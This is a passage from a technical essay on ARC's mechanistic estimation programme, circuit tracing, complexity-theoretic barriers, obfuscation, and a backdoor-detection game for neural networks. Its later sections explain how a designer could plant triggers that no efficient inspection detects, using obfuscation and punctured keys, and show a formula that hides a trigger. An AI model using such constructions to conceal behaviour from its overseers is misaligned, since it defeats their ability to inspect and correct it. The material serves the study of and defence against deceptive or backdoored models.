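*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's account of the programme, applies the same rule to the network's parts. If two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, the estimator may not assume that they are correlated in general, even if the samples come from a mechanistically calculated model of an earlier layer. The rule is this strict because a network might be deceptive because of how its components interact, even if each one is harmless.

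The same account has an example from number theory. The Liouville function assigns +1 to every whole number whose count of prime factors is even, and −1 to the rest. Suppose someone wants to estimate its average over the numbers up to 2^30, and the values at 1,000 of them add up to 40. Sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator can start by assuming that the values average zero and are unrelated, so the expected total stays at 40 and the estimate is 40/2^30, or about 4 × 10^-8. If the values do behave like coin tosses, the true average is probably around 3 × 10^-5 in size, so the mechanistic estimate is much closer.

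It doesn't matter whether the 1,000 numbers were random, because a mechanistic estimator may use randomness to choose what to examine, as long as it doesn't generalise from that to the rest. ARC also allows sampling to learn about the outside world, such as how often users ask for homework help. ARC reasons that training has optimised the network's parameters to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but nothing has optimised the world this way.

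Hilton describes the difference as one between deductive and inductive reasoning. He says people at ARC can now classify most cases with confidence, but don't yet have a definition that an outsider could apply.

Banning random choices would not be enough to rule out sampling. A standard technique from complexity theory shows this, although applying it here is a reconstruction. A seed about twice the length of x can generate a list of inputs, any two of which are independent when the seed is random. The average over such a list has the same expected squared error as the average over fully independent samples. So for any given θ and ε, at least one seed does as well as sampling on average over c. If π contains that seed, G can be deterministic and still match sampling. But G would still be generalising from a sample, and nobody would have learned anything about the network.

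This makes the principle hard to disprove. To show that no mechanistic estimator can meet the bounds, someone would first have to specify which algorithms count as mechanistic.

### Using an explanation without checking it

ARC requires G to use π efficiently, but not to verify that π is true. One reason is that a network can be unusual by pure luck. For example, every θ might give an unrelated random function, and someone might search through all of them for the one whose average output is furthest from one half. Nothing in that function's structure would explain its average. At most, π could include the claim that θ came from such a search, and G would have to use that claim without verifying it.

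ARC considers a version in which G must be able to verify π and is allowed |θ| times as long. The random functions show where this factor comes from. With N possible inputs, the average of one random yes-or-no function typically differs from one half by about 1/(2√N). The most extreme of 2^|θ| such functions differs by roughly √|θ| times as much. Sampling needs about N/|θ| runs to detect a gap of that size, so G can output "one half" and remain competitive with sampling up to that point. When sampling uses more runs than that, G's allowance of |θ| times as many is enough to evaluate all N inputs, so G can compute the average without needing information that θ is unlucky. For a network with a billion parameters, the extra factor is at least a billion, and ARC doesn't expect it to be feasible in practice.

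Complexity theory also gives a reason not to insist on perfect checking, though this argument is again a reconstruction. If a circuit always outputs TRUE, its variance is zero, so the error bound allows no error and some short π must make G output exactly 1. If no π could make G output exactly 1 for any other circuit, then this π would be a short proof that the circuit always outputs TRUE. But if NP and coNP differ, some circuits that always output TRUE have no such proof. ARC's principle avoids this problem because it allows a false π to produce a wrong estimate.

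### Finding the explanation during training

The main version of the principle covers existence and use, but an explanation that nobody can find is of little practical value. ARC therefore has a second version, called "train and explain". Let T be any training algorithm that turns a random seed s into parameters θ. The seed determines the initial weights and the random choice of training data at each step. ARC conjectures that for every T there is an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into an explanation π, with Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T)). G has the same time limit as before and must still be mechanistic, but the error bound is now an average over seeds as well as contexts:

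E_{c,s}[(G(T(s), E(s), c, ε) − E_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_{c,s}[Var_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)]].

Since E has the seed, it can follow the whole training run and add to π as structure appears in the weights. If explaining takes as much computation as training, the total computation doubles, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

Averaging over seeds makes this version easier to satisfy in one respect, because G may fail on networks that training rarely produces. If T and E both have unlimited time, this version reduces to the main one, since T can output the worst possible θ and E can output the most helpful π.

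Even "train and explain" is partly a claim about existence. The explaining algorithm E may be different for every training algorithm T, and E may be arbitrarily hard for people to design. Someone could therefore prove that a fast E exists for every T without being able to write down any of them.

ARC originally argued that explanations could be found efficiently because searching for an explanation should take no more computation than searching for the model. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* first considers and rejects the simple hope that explanations are always smaller than models. Its counterexample is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. The rules take about 200 bits to write down, but a regularity in the grid might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells.

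A search that takes little compute may still work in such cases. Gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid, can cause a strong correlation only if they often arise by chance. A search that takes as much compute as simulating the grid should therefore find them too. ARC found this plausible, but had no strong argument that it holds in the worst case and no compelling counterexample.

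Training has since become part of the main conjecture. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) conjecture that a mechanistic procedure can match any estimation procedure if it receives the training trajectory of the parameters or the process that selected them. They call the conjecture bold. It would imply, for example, that one could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the strengths and weaknesses of different strategies, without having the networks play.

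Other variants don't use π. The average-case version in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* requires only good estimates on average over random networks of an architecture, and ARC's results on random networks fall under this version. Random networks have little structure to explain, so this version largely avoids the problem of finding that structure.

Random computer programs are a harder case. ARC considers an estimator G that receives no advice π, only a random program that must stop after a million steps. As ε shrinks, the estimate has to converge to the right answer for every program, including the rare ones with elaborate structure. G would then probably have to search for that structure itself, so the time needed to find an explanation would become part of G's running time.

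### Circuits that people can read

Researchers who trace circuits in language models, by contrast, want explanations that people can read, and they don't try to guarantee an explanation for every network.

Anthropic's researchers introduced one of the main methods in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They train a replacement model, in which more interpretable components replace the network's multi-layer perceptrons (the layers that process each position in the text separately). They then trace the replacement model's computation on a chosen prompt and draw the steps as an attribution graph. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues extended the graphs to attention, which moves information between positions. They explain which features of the text make the model attend to one position over another.

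The stated aims are modest. When Anthropic released its tools in May 2025, it wrote that the graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps behind a particular output. In a joint review by several laboratories, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare the work to biology because nobody deliberately designed the mechanisms inside these models.

An attribution graph describes a network's computation on one prompt, whereas ARC's estimator has to give an average over all inputs. A researcher who finds the same mechanism in ten graphs can reasonably expect it on similar prompts, but ARC's rule forbids this kind of inference.

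Some methods make circuits readable by abstracting away computations that people only partly understand. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao et al., 2025) objects that the resulting circuits may reflect the chosen abstractions as well as the model's real mechanisms. Gao and colleagues instead train language models in which the vast majority of weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they then prune the model to the smallest circuit that can still do the task.

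One task is to close a string in Python code with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes a circuit that does this with two neurons in an early layer and one attention step in a later layer. One neuron detects quotation marks, and the other distinguishes single from double. The attention step then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The circuit still performs the task when the researchers remove the rest of the model, and the model fails when they delete the circuit's few connections.

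This comes closer to ARC's aim, because the circuit describes how the model does a task in general, not just on one prompt. But the deletion tests are still inductive, since they measure performance on examples. OpenAI says that its sparse models are much smaller than frontier models, that large parts of their computation remain unexplained, and that circuits for more complicated behaviours are harder to explain completely. Gao doubts that anyone will use the method to pretrain frontier models directly, because sparse models are so expensive to train and run.

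| Programme | What must exist | How people use or check it | How they find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching sampling principle, main version | A π of length O(\|θ\|) for every θ | G matches sampling at the same cost and need not check π | No requirement |
| "Train and explain" | A good enough π on average over training seeds | Same as the main version | An algorithm about as fast as training |
| Attribution graphs | A partial account of one output | People read the graph and test it on the model | Tracing a replacement model, with no general time bound |
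| Weight-sparse transformers | A small circuit for a chosen task, in a network trained to be sparse | People read the circuit and test it by deletion | Pruning, after expensive training |

ARC suggested in *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* that finding an explanation people can understand is probably much harder than finding any explanation, and that obstacles to its own plans would probably have counterparts in mechanistic interpretability. The second claim is plausible for obstacles that affect ordinary trained networks. But the main version of the principle covers every possible θ, so a single family of specially constructed networks could refute it. Circuit researchers could accept that result and continue their work, because they choose which networks to study and can make those networks easier to read with sparse training.

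## Does the natural proofs argument apply when the weights can be read?

A network that computes a pseudorandom function looks random when only its inputs and outputs are visible, but its weights contain the key. Whether the natural proofs barrier limits a method of explanation therefore depends mostly on whether the method reads the weights.

The argument below and its tests are reconstructions, because the closest publications cover only parts of the argument. Krishnan and Mossel apply the natural proofs argument to proofs about what shallow networks can compute, not to explanations of those networks. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) derives limits on testing a model from outside and notes that probing its internals avoids them. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) uses pseudorandom functions to argue that such probes can also fail, but it treats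 the internal computation as a black box and only conjectures that the result extends to readable weights.

### The argument at full strength

Suppose a method reads the complete truth table of a network with n input bits and decides, in time polynomial in N = 2^n, whether the function has structure. Suppose also that it finds structure in every function that a polynomial-size network computes, but finds none in at least a fraction 1/N^c of all functions, for some constant c. Then the functions in which it finds no structure form a natural property against P/poly. The property is constructive because the method runs in polynomial time, large because it holds for at least that fraction of functions, and useful because no polynomial-size network computes a function that has it. If strong enough pseudorandom generators exist, no such method exists.

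The method doesn't even have to produce an explanation, only to detect that there is something to explain.

Shallow networks are enough to defeat it. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), five layers of majority gates can compute Naor and Reingold's functions, which are pseudorandom if factoring is hard enough. Each layer of majority gates can be converted into two ReLU layers, so a ten-layer ReLU network can compute the same functions.

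The obstacle is computing time, not missing information. For a pseudorandom function with 128-bit keys and one-bit outputs, a wrong key matches the function's outputs on 150 inputs with probability about 2^-150. The chance that any of the 2^128 wrong keys does so is about one in four million, so the outputs almost certainly determine the key, but no efficient algorithm can find it. Leslie Valiant noted in 1984 that pseudorandom functions would be impossible to learn efficiently for this reason.

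### A network with its key in the weights

Suppose F is a pseudorandom function that starts by XORing each input bit with a key bit, as many ciphers do. A network can do this with one neuron per input bit. If the key bit is 0, the neuron has weight 1 and bias 0, so it outputs the input bit x. If the key bit is 1, it has weight −1 and bias 1, so it outputs 1 − x. Later layers that use key bits can store them in the same way.

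Anyone who knows this design can read a 128-bit key k off the signs of 128 weights. "This network computes F with key k" is a complete account of the mechanism. It is short and easy to check by building the standard network for F with key k and comparing the two networks weight by weight. The account predicts every output and the effect of changing the network, since switching the neuron for one key bit from weight 1 and bias 0 to weight −1 and bias 1 flips that bit. The function still passes every efficient test for randomness that uses only its outputs.

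Partial access to the internals can be enough to find the key. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes black-box access, which allows only queries, from grey-box access, which might include neuron activations, and white-box access, which includes the weights. It adds "outside-the-box" access to information about how developers built the system. In the example, one run with grey-box access reveals the key, because the first layer's activations on an all-zero input are the key bits. Outside-the-box access would also work if the developers kept a record of how they chose the key.

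A complete account of the mechanism doesn't answer every question about the network. Suppose a network takes 80-bit inputs and outputs 1 only when the first 100 bits of F(k, x) are all zero. If we treat these bits as fair coin tosses, each input has a 2^-100 chance of producing a 1, so the chance that any of the 2^80 inputs does is about one in a million. Someone who knows F and k can give this estimate, but might have to try all 2^80 inputs to be certain that none produces a 1. Aaronson points out in *Theory and AI Alignment* that deciding whether some input makes a network output 1 is NP-hard in general, even for someone who has the weights.

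Other questions can be answered without the key. The average output of a one-bit pseudorandom function must be extremely close to one half for nearly every key, since otherwise a tester could recognise the function by sampling. An estimator of the kind ARC wants could therefore estimate this average as one half.

### Which conditions carry over

The example shows that some step of the argument fails once a method can read the weights. The conditions on a natural property differ from those on an explanation method in several ways, some much more important than others.

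| Condition | Natural property | Method that reads a network |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A truth table of 2^n bits | The weights |
| Running time | Polynomial in 2^n | Polynomial in the size of the network |
| Largeness | Accepts many random functions | No agreed counterpart, perhaps a condition on random networks |
| Usefulness | Rejects every function with small circuits | Explains every network, or only trained ones |
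| Advice | At most a string that depends on n | An explanation π for each network |

The proof fails for methods that read weights because their input is a network instead of a truth table. Razborov and Rudich turn a natural property into an attack by running its test on truth tables, which an attacker can fill in by querying the function. To use a weight-reading method the same way, the attacker would need a network that computes F(k, x). But the attacker has only outputs, and building the network from those would already break F.

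The comparison also requires a network that computes a typical random function, and no network of practical size does. Nearly all functions on n bits need around 2^n/n gates, which is more than 10^36 for 128 inputs. A method that reads weights could therefore report "this function has a small circuit" for every practical network and be correct. Detecting structure is then no longer the difficult part, although the report would be worthless as an explanation.

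A test on truth tables must also treat two networks alike if they compute the same function, however differently they work.

Complexity theorists have themselves used circuit descriptions to get past the barrier. Ryan Williams proved that NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP, contains problems that no polynomial-size, constant-depth circuits can solve, even with gates that count modulo a fixed number. *Separating Circuits* (2021) says his method avoids the barrier partly because it analyses compact circuit descriptions instead of truth tables. *Succinct Hitting Sets and Barriers to Proving Algebraic Circuits Lower Bounds* (2017) lists his result among those that seem to circumvent the barrier, and concludes that researchers do not yet fully understand what the barrier implies.

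The difference in running time doesn't help methods that only query the network, because ordinary pseudorandom functions are enough to defeat practical ones. A method that reads the weights can find the key in the example in polynomial time.

Largeness is harder to translate. A random function is a clear standard, but random networks can behave quite differently from random functions. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* notes that under some of the most natural distributions, most random circuits give the same output whatever the input. Instead, ARC uses reversible circuits, in which every gate can run backwards, because researchers conjecture that deep random ones look like random permutations.

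For neural networks, the answer depends on the activation function. Aaronson and John Dunbar studied random networks that are exponentially wider than they are deep. They found that the outputs on different inputs quickly become uncorrelated if and only if the activation function averages zero over a standard normal distribution. The ReLU averages about 0.4, so the activations for all inputs share a component that grows with depth. In a very wide random ReLU network without biases, the cosine similarity between two orthogonal inputs rises from 0 to about 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.87 after ten. Subtracting the average from the ReLU removes this effect.

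Having uncorrelated outputs is a much weaker property than pseudorandomness. Let f(x) be the parity of a secret random subset of the input bits, XORed with another secret random bit. The outputs on any two different inputs are independent, but f(x), f(y), f(x XOR y) and f(0) always XOR to 0, so a tester can recognise such a function with a few queries. Nobody can state the barrier for methods that read weights without a distribution of networks to take the place of random functions. Razborov and Rudich had the same problem with monotone circuits.

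The argument needs a weaker form of usefulness than the definition requires. An attack on F needs only a test that accepts random functions noticeably more often than it accepts F with a random key. A method that doesn't read the weights is therefore impossible even if it is allowed to fail on some networks, as long as it must succeed on most networks that compute F. The main version of ARC's matching sampling principle includes these networks. Researchers who study only trained language models can leave them out, unless training produces something similar.

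Algebraic circuits add and multiply numbers instead of combining bits. *Succinct Hitting Sets and Barriers to Proving Algebraic Circuits Lower Bounds* notes that there is very little evidence for algebraic pseudorandom functions, so it is unclear whether a natural proofs barrier applies to these circuits. Whether the barrier applies to trained networks similarly depends on which functions they compute, and knowing that some choice of weights gives a pseudorandom function isn't enough to determine that.

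Advice undermines the argument even if nobody sees the weights. Suppose a checker receives a truth table for n = 20 and a 128-bit string π. It computes F(π, x) for all 1,048,576 inputs x and accepts if the results match the table. If the table was generated by F under some key, the checker accepts when π is that key. At most 2^128 of the 2^1,048,576 possible tables have any π that works, so almost no random table passes. The checker therefore separates F's tables from random ones almost perfectly, but it doesn't break the cryptography because attackers don't have π.

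This is possible because a natural property certifies that a function has no simple structure, while an explanation certifies that it has some. An efficient test that takes no advice can do both, since one can swap its answers. Swapping doesn't generally work for a test that takes advice, because a key proves that a table is structured, but there may be no comparable string to prove that a table has no structure.

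If its assumption holds, the barrier therefore seriously limits methods that see only inputs and outputs. But it doesn't show that explanations are missing or hard to check, and it doesn't limit finding them in the weights. It also doesn't guarantee that weights are readable. The key in the example was in plain view, but a hostile designer would try to hide it, a problem covered by the theory of program obfuscation.

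### Hiding a string from a black-box tester

The older relativization barrier also depends on the difference between querying a computation and looking inside it. In *Relativizations of the P =? NP Question*, Baker, Gill and Solovay (1975) built two very different oracles. One solves one of the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, to which all other such problems reduce. With access to this oracle, P and NP both contain exactly those problems, so they are equal.

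The oracle that separates P from NP hides strings from polynomial-time machines. For each machine, the construction picks a length n large enough that the machine can make fewer than 2^n queries. The machine must decide whether the oracle contains any string of length n, and the oracle answers "no" to every query about a string of that length. If the machine then decides that there is no such string, the construction adds one that the machine didn't query. If it decides that there is one, the construction adds nothing. Every machine is therefore wrong at least once, yet the problem is in NP because the hidden string is a certificate.

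A single neuron can hide a secret 128-bit string y from a tester in the same way. The neuron has weight 1 wherever y has a 1 and weight −1 wherever y has a 0, and it fires when the weighted sum reaches the number of ones in y. It fires only on y. If y was chosen at random, a tester who makes a million queries finds it with probability about 2^-108, and this limit holds without any cryptographic assumption. Someone who sees the weights can read y from their signs.

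### How IP = PSPACE escaped

PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, and IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs. Fortnow and his colleagues found interactive proofs for coNP, which led to Adi Shamir's proof that IP = PSPACE. Neither result holds with Fortnow and Sipser's oracle, so the proofs must use something that a black box doesn't provide. According to Aaronson and Wigderson, this is arithmetization, which replaces logic gates with arithmetic.

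The formula "x1 OR x2" shows how it works. The polynomial p(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 − x1x2 agrees with the formula when the variables are 0 or 1, but it also has values at other numbers. Suppose a prover claims that the formula is true for three of the four possible inputs, which means that p sums to 3 over them. (In the real protocol, all arithmetic is modulo a large prime.)

1. The prover sends the polynomial g(z) = p(z, 0) + p(z, 1), which is z + 1. The checker verifies that g(0) + g(1) = 1 + 2 = 3.
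2. The checker picks a random number, say 5, and now expects p(5, 0) + p(5, 1) to equal g(5) = 6.
3. The prover sends h(z) = p(5, z), which is 5 − 4z. The checker verifies that h(0) + h(1) = 5 + 1 = 6.
4. The checker picks another random number, say 7, and calculates h(7) = −23. It then calculates p(5, 7) = 5 + 7 − 35 = −23 from the formula and accepts.

A prover who claimed a wrong total would have to send a wrong polynomial in some round. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so a verifier who picks a random number from a large range will almost always catch the lie. The protocol takes n rounds for n variables, although the sum has 2^n terms.

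In the last step the checker needs the value of p at (5, 7), which isn't a row of the truth table. It can calculate this value from the formula, but it couldn't if part of the formula were an oracle that accepts only bits, so the proof does not relativize.

Researchers have disagreed about which feature of computation makes the difference. Sanjeev Arora, Impagliazzo and Umesh Vazirani pointed to local checkability, the ability to check a computation by looking at small pieces of it. In *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*, Fortnow argues against this because computations with an oracle are still locally checkable if machines have reasonable access to the oracle. He attributes the difference to algebra instead, and shows that IP = PSPACE still holds for oracles with suitable algebraic structure.

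### Algebrization and the limits of the parallel

Aaronson and Wigderson asked how much further arithmetization could go. They let some machines query a low-degree extension of the oracle, a polynomial that matches the oracle on bits and is also defined on other values. The checker can then complete the last step of the protocol by querying the extension. They showed that the main results based on arithmetization, including IP = PSPACE, still hold in this setting. But whether P equals NP there depends on the choice of oracle and extension, so settling P versus NP will require techniques that use properties of computation these extensions don't capture.

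Under the original definition of algebrization, two statements might each algebrize while a conclusion that follows from them does not, as Aydınlıoğlu and Bach (2017) explain in *Affine Relativization*. This leaves open that known techniques could get past the barrier when combined. Aydınlıoğlu and Bach's repaired definition closes this gap and still puts P versus NP out of reach of those techniques.

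Algebrization is directly relevant to ARC's goal of estimating average outputs because a single query to a function's multilinear extension (a polynomial in which no variable has a power above 1) gives the function's average over all 2^n inputs. The query sets every variable to 1/2. Aaronson and Wigderson credit this observation to Ali Juma, Kabanets, Charles Rackoff and Amir Shpilka.

For the circuit (x1 AND x2) AND (x2 AND x3), replacing each AND with multiplication gives x1·x2²·x3, which equals 1/16 when each input is 1/2. This calculation wrongly treats the two brackets as independent. On bits, x2² is the same as x2, so the multilinear extension is x1·x2·x3, which gives the correct average, 1/8. Removing the square is easy here, but evaluating the multilinear extension of an arbitrary circuit is as hard as counting the inputs that make it output 1.

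"Opening the box" fairly describes what happened with IP = PSPACE, and it gives good reason not to assume that limits on black-box methods also apply to methods that read weights. But the parallel to interpretability has limits. Relativization and algebrization concern proofs about whole classes of problems, so neither implies a theorem about algorithms that examine a particular network. The checker also makes little use of the formula. It uses it only at the end, to evaluate the polynomial at one point, and algebrization shows that this much access leads to a new barrier.

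The protocol also offers little help with finding explanations. Because its checker can read the formula, it can check the answer efficiently with the prover's help. But the prover has to compute sums with exponentially many terms, and no known method does this efficiently in general. ARC's programme would still need an efficient way to obtain π.

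## Can obfuscated programs block explanation?

To hide a key, a hostile designer could rewrite a network so that it computes the same function but reveals as little as possible about how. Programmers call this obfuscation. According to Jain, Lin and Sahai's *Indistinguishability obfuscation*, cryptographers have considered a "one-way compiler", which turns programs into incomprehensible but equivalent ones, since at least 1976. If a good enough one-way compiler exists, access to the weights can be much less useful than it seems.

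### What an obfuscator can hide

Ideally, an obfuscated program would reveal nothing beyond what people could learn by querying it. In 2001 Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that this is impossible in general. Their argument uses two secret strings, α and β. One program outputs β on the input α and 0 on every other input. A second program takes a program as its input and outputs 1 if that program turns α into β. Someone who can only query the two programs will almost never find α, so the first program looks as if it always outputs 0. But anyone who has the first program's code can feed it to the second and get a 1, even if they can't read the code.

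Barak and his colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). An obfuscator of this kind is an efficient randomised algorithm that meets two conditions:

- The circuit iO(C) gives the same output as C on every input.
- If C0 and C1 have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell iO(C0) from iO(C1).

The size condition is easy to meet, because a designer can pad the smaller circuit with useless gates.

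One very slow obfuscator goes through all circuits in a fixed order and outputs the first one that computes the same function as the input circuit. It turns any two equivalent circuits into the same circuit, so the results can't be told apart. But if the input is ARC's eight-input circuit, which always outputs TRUE, the result is a trivial circuit that anyone can understand. So iO hides whatever distinguishes one equivalent circuit from another, including the designer's original mechanism, but it doesn't guarantee that the resulting program is unreadable.

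This makes iO the white-box counterpart of the natural proofs argument, although the comparison is a reconstruction. Suppose a method reads the weights to check whether the bottom half of a circuit negates the top half. The right answer is yes for ARC's circuit and no for a padded circuit of the same size that always outputs TRUE. After both circuits are obfuscated, the method must return yes about equally often for each, since otherwise it would tell them apart. It is then limited like a test on truth tables, which has to treat equivalent circuits alike.

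Pseudorandom functions defeat black-box methods even when nobody tries to hide anything, while iO matters only for circuits that a person or process has obfuscated. iO also doesn't directly guarantee that a pseudorandom function's key stays hidden, because networks with different keys compute different functions. Hiding the key requires an additional cryptographic tool.

### Do the 2026 results threaten obfuscation?

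In 2013 Sanjam Garg and colleagues published the first candidate for an efficient obfuscator, but other researchers later broke the assumption behind it and those behind several successors. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) gave the first construction that relies only on problems cryptographers had already studied for other purposes.

The construction needs four assumptions, and each must hold against attacks that take time 2^(λ^c) for some constant c > 0, where the security parameter λ sets the sizes of the keys and other secrets. This strength matters because the security proofs of all known general constructions lose a factor exponential in the length of the program's input, as Jain and Jin point out in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation via Mathematical Proofs of Equivalence*. For a black-and-white image of 784 pixels, the factor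 is around 2^784, so if c is 1/2, λ must exceed 784², or about 615,000.

No published work appears to check these assumptions against the results of 2026, so the last column of the table is an inference.

| Assumption | What must be hard | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| SXDH | Telling g^(xy) from a random element, given g^x and g^y, in each of two linked groups | A fast discrete logarithm algorithm for either group would break it |
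| Learning with errors (LWE) | Telling linear equations with small errors from random ones | No public attack is fast enough |
| Learning parity with noise (LPN) over large fields | The same, but with few errors, which can be large | No known effect |
| A generator with constant locality | Telling its output from random bits, though each bit depends on only a few seed bits | The new satisfiability algorithms apply directly, but are too slow |

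The generator is the clearest target for the algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Each output bit depends on a constant number of seed bits, so the satisfiability attack on generators needs no extra variables for gates and takes time 2^o(n) for a seed of n bits. As with the natural proofs barrier, this is too slow to break the obfuscator, which needs only hardness 2^(n^c) for some c > 0. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) quotes a simplified proof by Shiva Kintali, which gives an algorithm that takes roughly 2^(εn) time for any fixed ε > 0. Reducing ε shrinks the constant multiplying n in the exponent, but does not replace n with a smaller power of n.

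SXDH would be at risk if the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December affect discrete logarithms in the relevant groups. A large quantum computer would break SXDH in any case. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from LPN, DLIN and PRGs* (2022) gives a later construction that does not rely on LWE, but it does rely on DLIN, which also fails if discrete logarithms are easy.

The companies said that the US post-quantum standards, some of which use relatives of LWE, are unaffected. This is only partly reassuring, because the obfuscator needs LWE with much smaller errors relative to the modulus, which makes the problem easier to attack.

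Breaking one of the four assumptions would remove the support for this construction, but it would not show that obfuscation is impossible. If P equalled NP, for example, the slow search for the first equivalent circuit would become fast, so an efficient obfuscator would exist. But one-way functions would then not exist, and most uses of obfuscation also need them.

At present iO is a theoretical tool. In 2017 an obfuscated program that computed the AND of 32 bits took up 11.6 gigabytes.

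### A game about backdoors

A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it misbehave on inputs containing a secret trigger. Cryptographers have shown that a designer can plant backdoors that no efficient inspection of the model will detect. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) therefore study an easier task for the defender. The defender has the complete model and one input, and must decide whether that input triggers the backdoor.

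They define the task through a game for a class of functions:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f from the class.
2. A referee draws a random trigger x* from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but may differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The referee tosses a coin and gives the defender either f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*. The defender can also draw random examples of the function's behaviour, and must say which case it is.

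The order of the first two steps is essential. Suppose the class contains, for each possible input, the function that outputs 1 only on that input. An attacker who saw x* before choosing f could choose the function that outputs 1 only on x*, then choose as f* the function that outputs 1 only on some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would almost always see a function that outputs 1 on a single random input, and an unrelated input on which it outputs 0. The attacker would have removed a backdoor instead of inserting one, and the defender could only guess which function it had received.

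With unlimited computing time, the defender's chance of winning depends on the class's VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs on which functions from the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can win with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and that no method can guarantee more than 1 − (d−1)ε/2. These bounds apply unless they fall below one half, the probability of winning by guessing.

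The defender relearns the function. It draws about 1/(5ε) examples, uses them to predict the output on the suspicious input, repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. It rejects the input if the vote disagrees with the model's output. If the model was the backdoored function f*, most batches of examples contain no input where f and f* differ, so the predictions tend to match f. This works because a backdoored function that differs so rarely from f must be unusual for its class, and learning from a small sample doesn't reproduce what makes it unusual.

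The optimal prediction method takes exponential time. But if an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class from random examples, the defender can use that algorithm instead, without reading the weights. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable, meaning that a polynomial-time defender wins with high probability whenever ε is small enough.

A class of functions can be defendable without being efficiently learnable, at least if all programs can consult a shared random function. A class of 2^n unrelated random functions is impossible to learn efficiently, but any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no f* close enough to f. If the attacker may also change any function at one input, the defender can find that input by reading the function's description. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that pseudorandom functions could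 replace the random ones.

### Why general circuits are indefensible

If one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscators exist, an efficient defender can do almost no better than guess for circuits of polynomial size. The proof uses a puncturable pseudorandom function to hide the special treatment of x*. Someone who holds the function's key K can turn it into a punctured key that gives the right output everywhere except at one chosen input. Someone with only the punctured key can't tell the right output at that input from a random bit.

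The attacker starts with an obfuscated circuit f for the function with key K. After seeing x*, the attacker punctures K at x*, builds a circuit f* that uses the punctured key and stores the wrong output for x* separately, and then obfuscates f*.

The argument that the defender can't detect the change uses a third obfuscated circuit, g, which has the same design as f* but stores the right output for x*.

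- f and g compute the same function, so iO makes them indistinguishable after padding, even to someone who knows x*.
- g and f* differ only in one stored bit. Anyone who could tell them apart could tell the right output for x* from a coin toss, which the punctured key doesn't allow.
- The trigger was random and f didn't depend on it, so f with x* looks exactly like f with a fresh input.

Together, these steps show that f with a random input is indistinguishable from f* with its trigger, even to a defender who has the full circuit and the input. The two functions differ only on the trigger, which is one of 2^n inputs.

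The defender again has enough information. A class of circuits that take a million bits to describe has VC dimension at most a million. For n = 128 and ε = 2^-128, the bound for unlimited defenders gives a failure probability below 10^-31.

The theorem rules out an efficient general method for recognising a trigger from the finished circuit, but it doesn't refute ARC's matching sampling principle. The averages of f and f* differ by only 2^-n, so a good estimate for one is a good estimate for the other. The principle also allows an explanation π, and the obfuscator's own input is an obvious candidate.

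### Decision trees and a harder formula

Some classes, such as decision trees, have a defence that is much faster than learning. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time and follows branches until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. If inputs are uniformly random, the defender only needs to run the tree on the suspicious input and count how many different bits it reads.

If a tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the defender wants to be wrong at most 1% of the time, the defender rejects any input that reaches its leaf after 17 or more bits. A random input reaches a particular leaf that deep with probability at most 2^-17, so all such leaves together receive less than 1% of inputs.

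The trigger, however, almost certainly reaches a deep leaf of the backdoored tree. Suppose f reads a bits on x*, and f* reads b bits. Every input that agrees with x* on all these bits reaches the same two leaves, so f and f* differ on it too. Such inputs make up at least 2^-(a+b) of all inputs. If ε is below 10^-10, a + b must be at least 34. The trigger was random, so a is at most 16 with probability above 99%, in which case b is at least 18.

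Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses the way the tree computes its answer and runs the tree on no other input. They would like to have more examples, but simple generalisations fail. For a formula made of AND and OR gates, one might check whether the gates receive an unusual combination of inputs. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. With four inputs, the original function is x4 AND x3, and the backdoored formula is

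((x1 OR (x4 AND x2)) AND x2 OR (x4 AND x3)) AND x3.

Multiplying out the brackets shows that it equals (x1 AND x2 AND x3) OR (x4 AND x3), so it differs from the original only on the input 1110. In the longer versions, the trigger is one input in 2^n, yet every gate receives each combination of its input values at least one time in eight. The rare trigger becomes visible only after someone rewrites the formula. A mild form of hiding therefore needs no cryptography, although elementary algebra undoes it here. It is an open question whether polynomial-size formulas are efficiently defendable in general.

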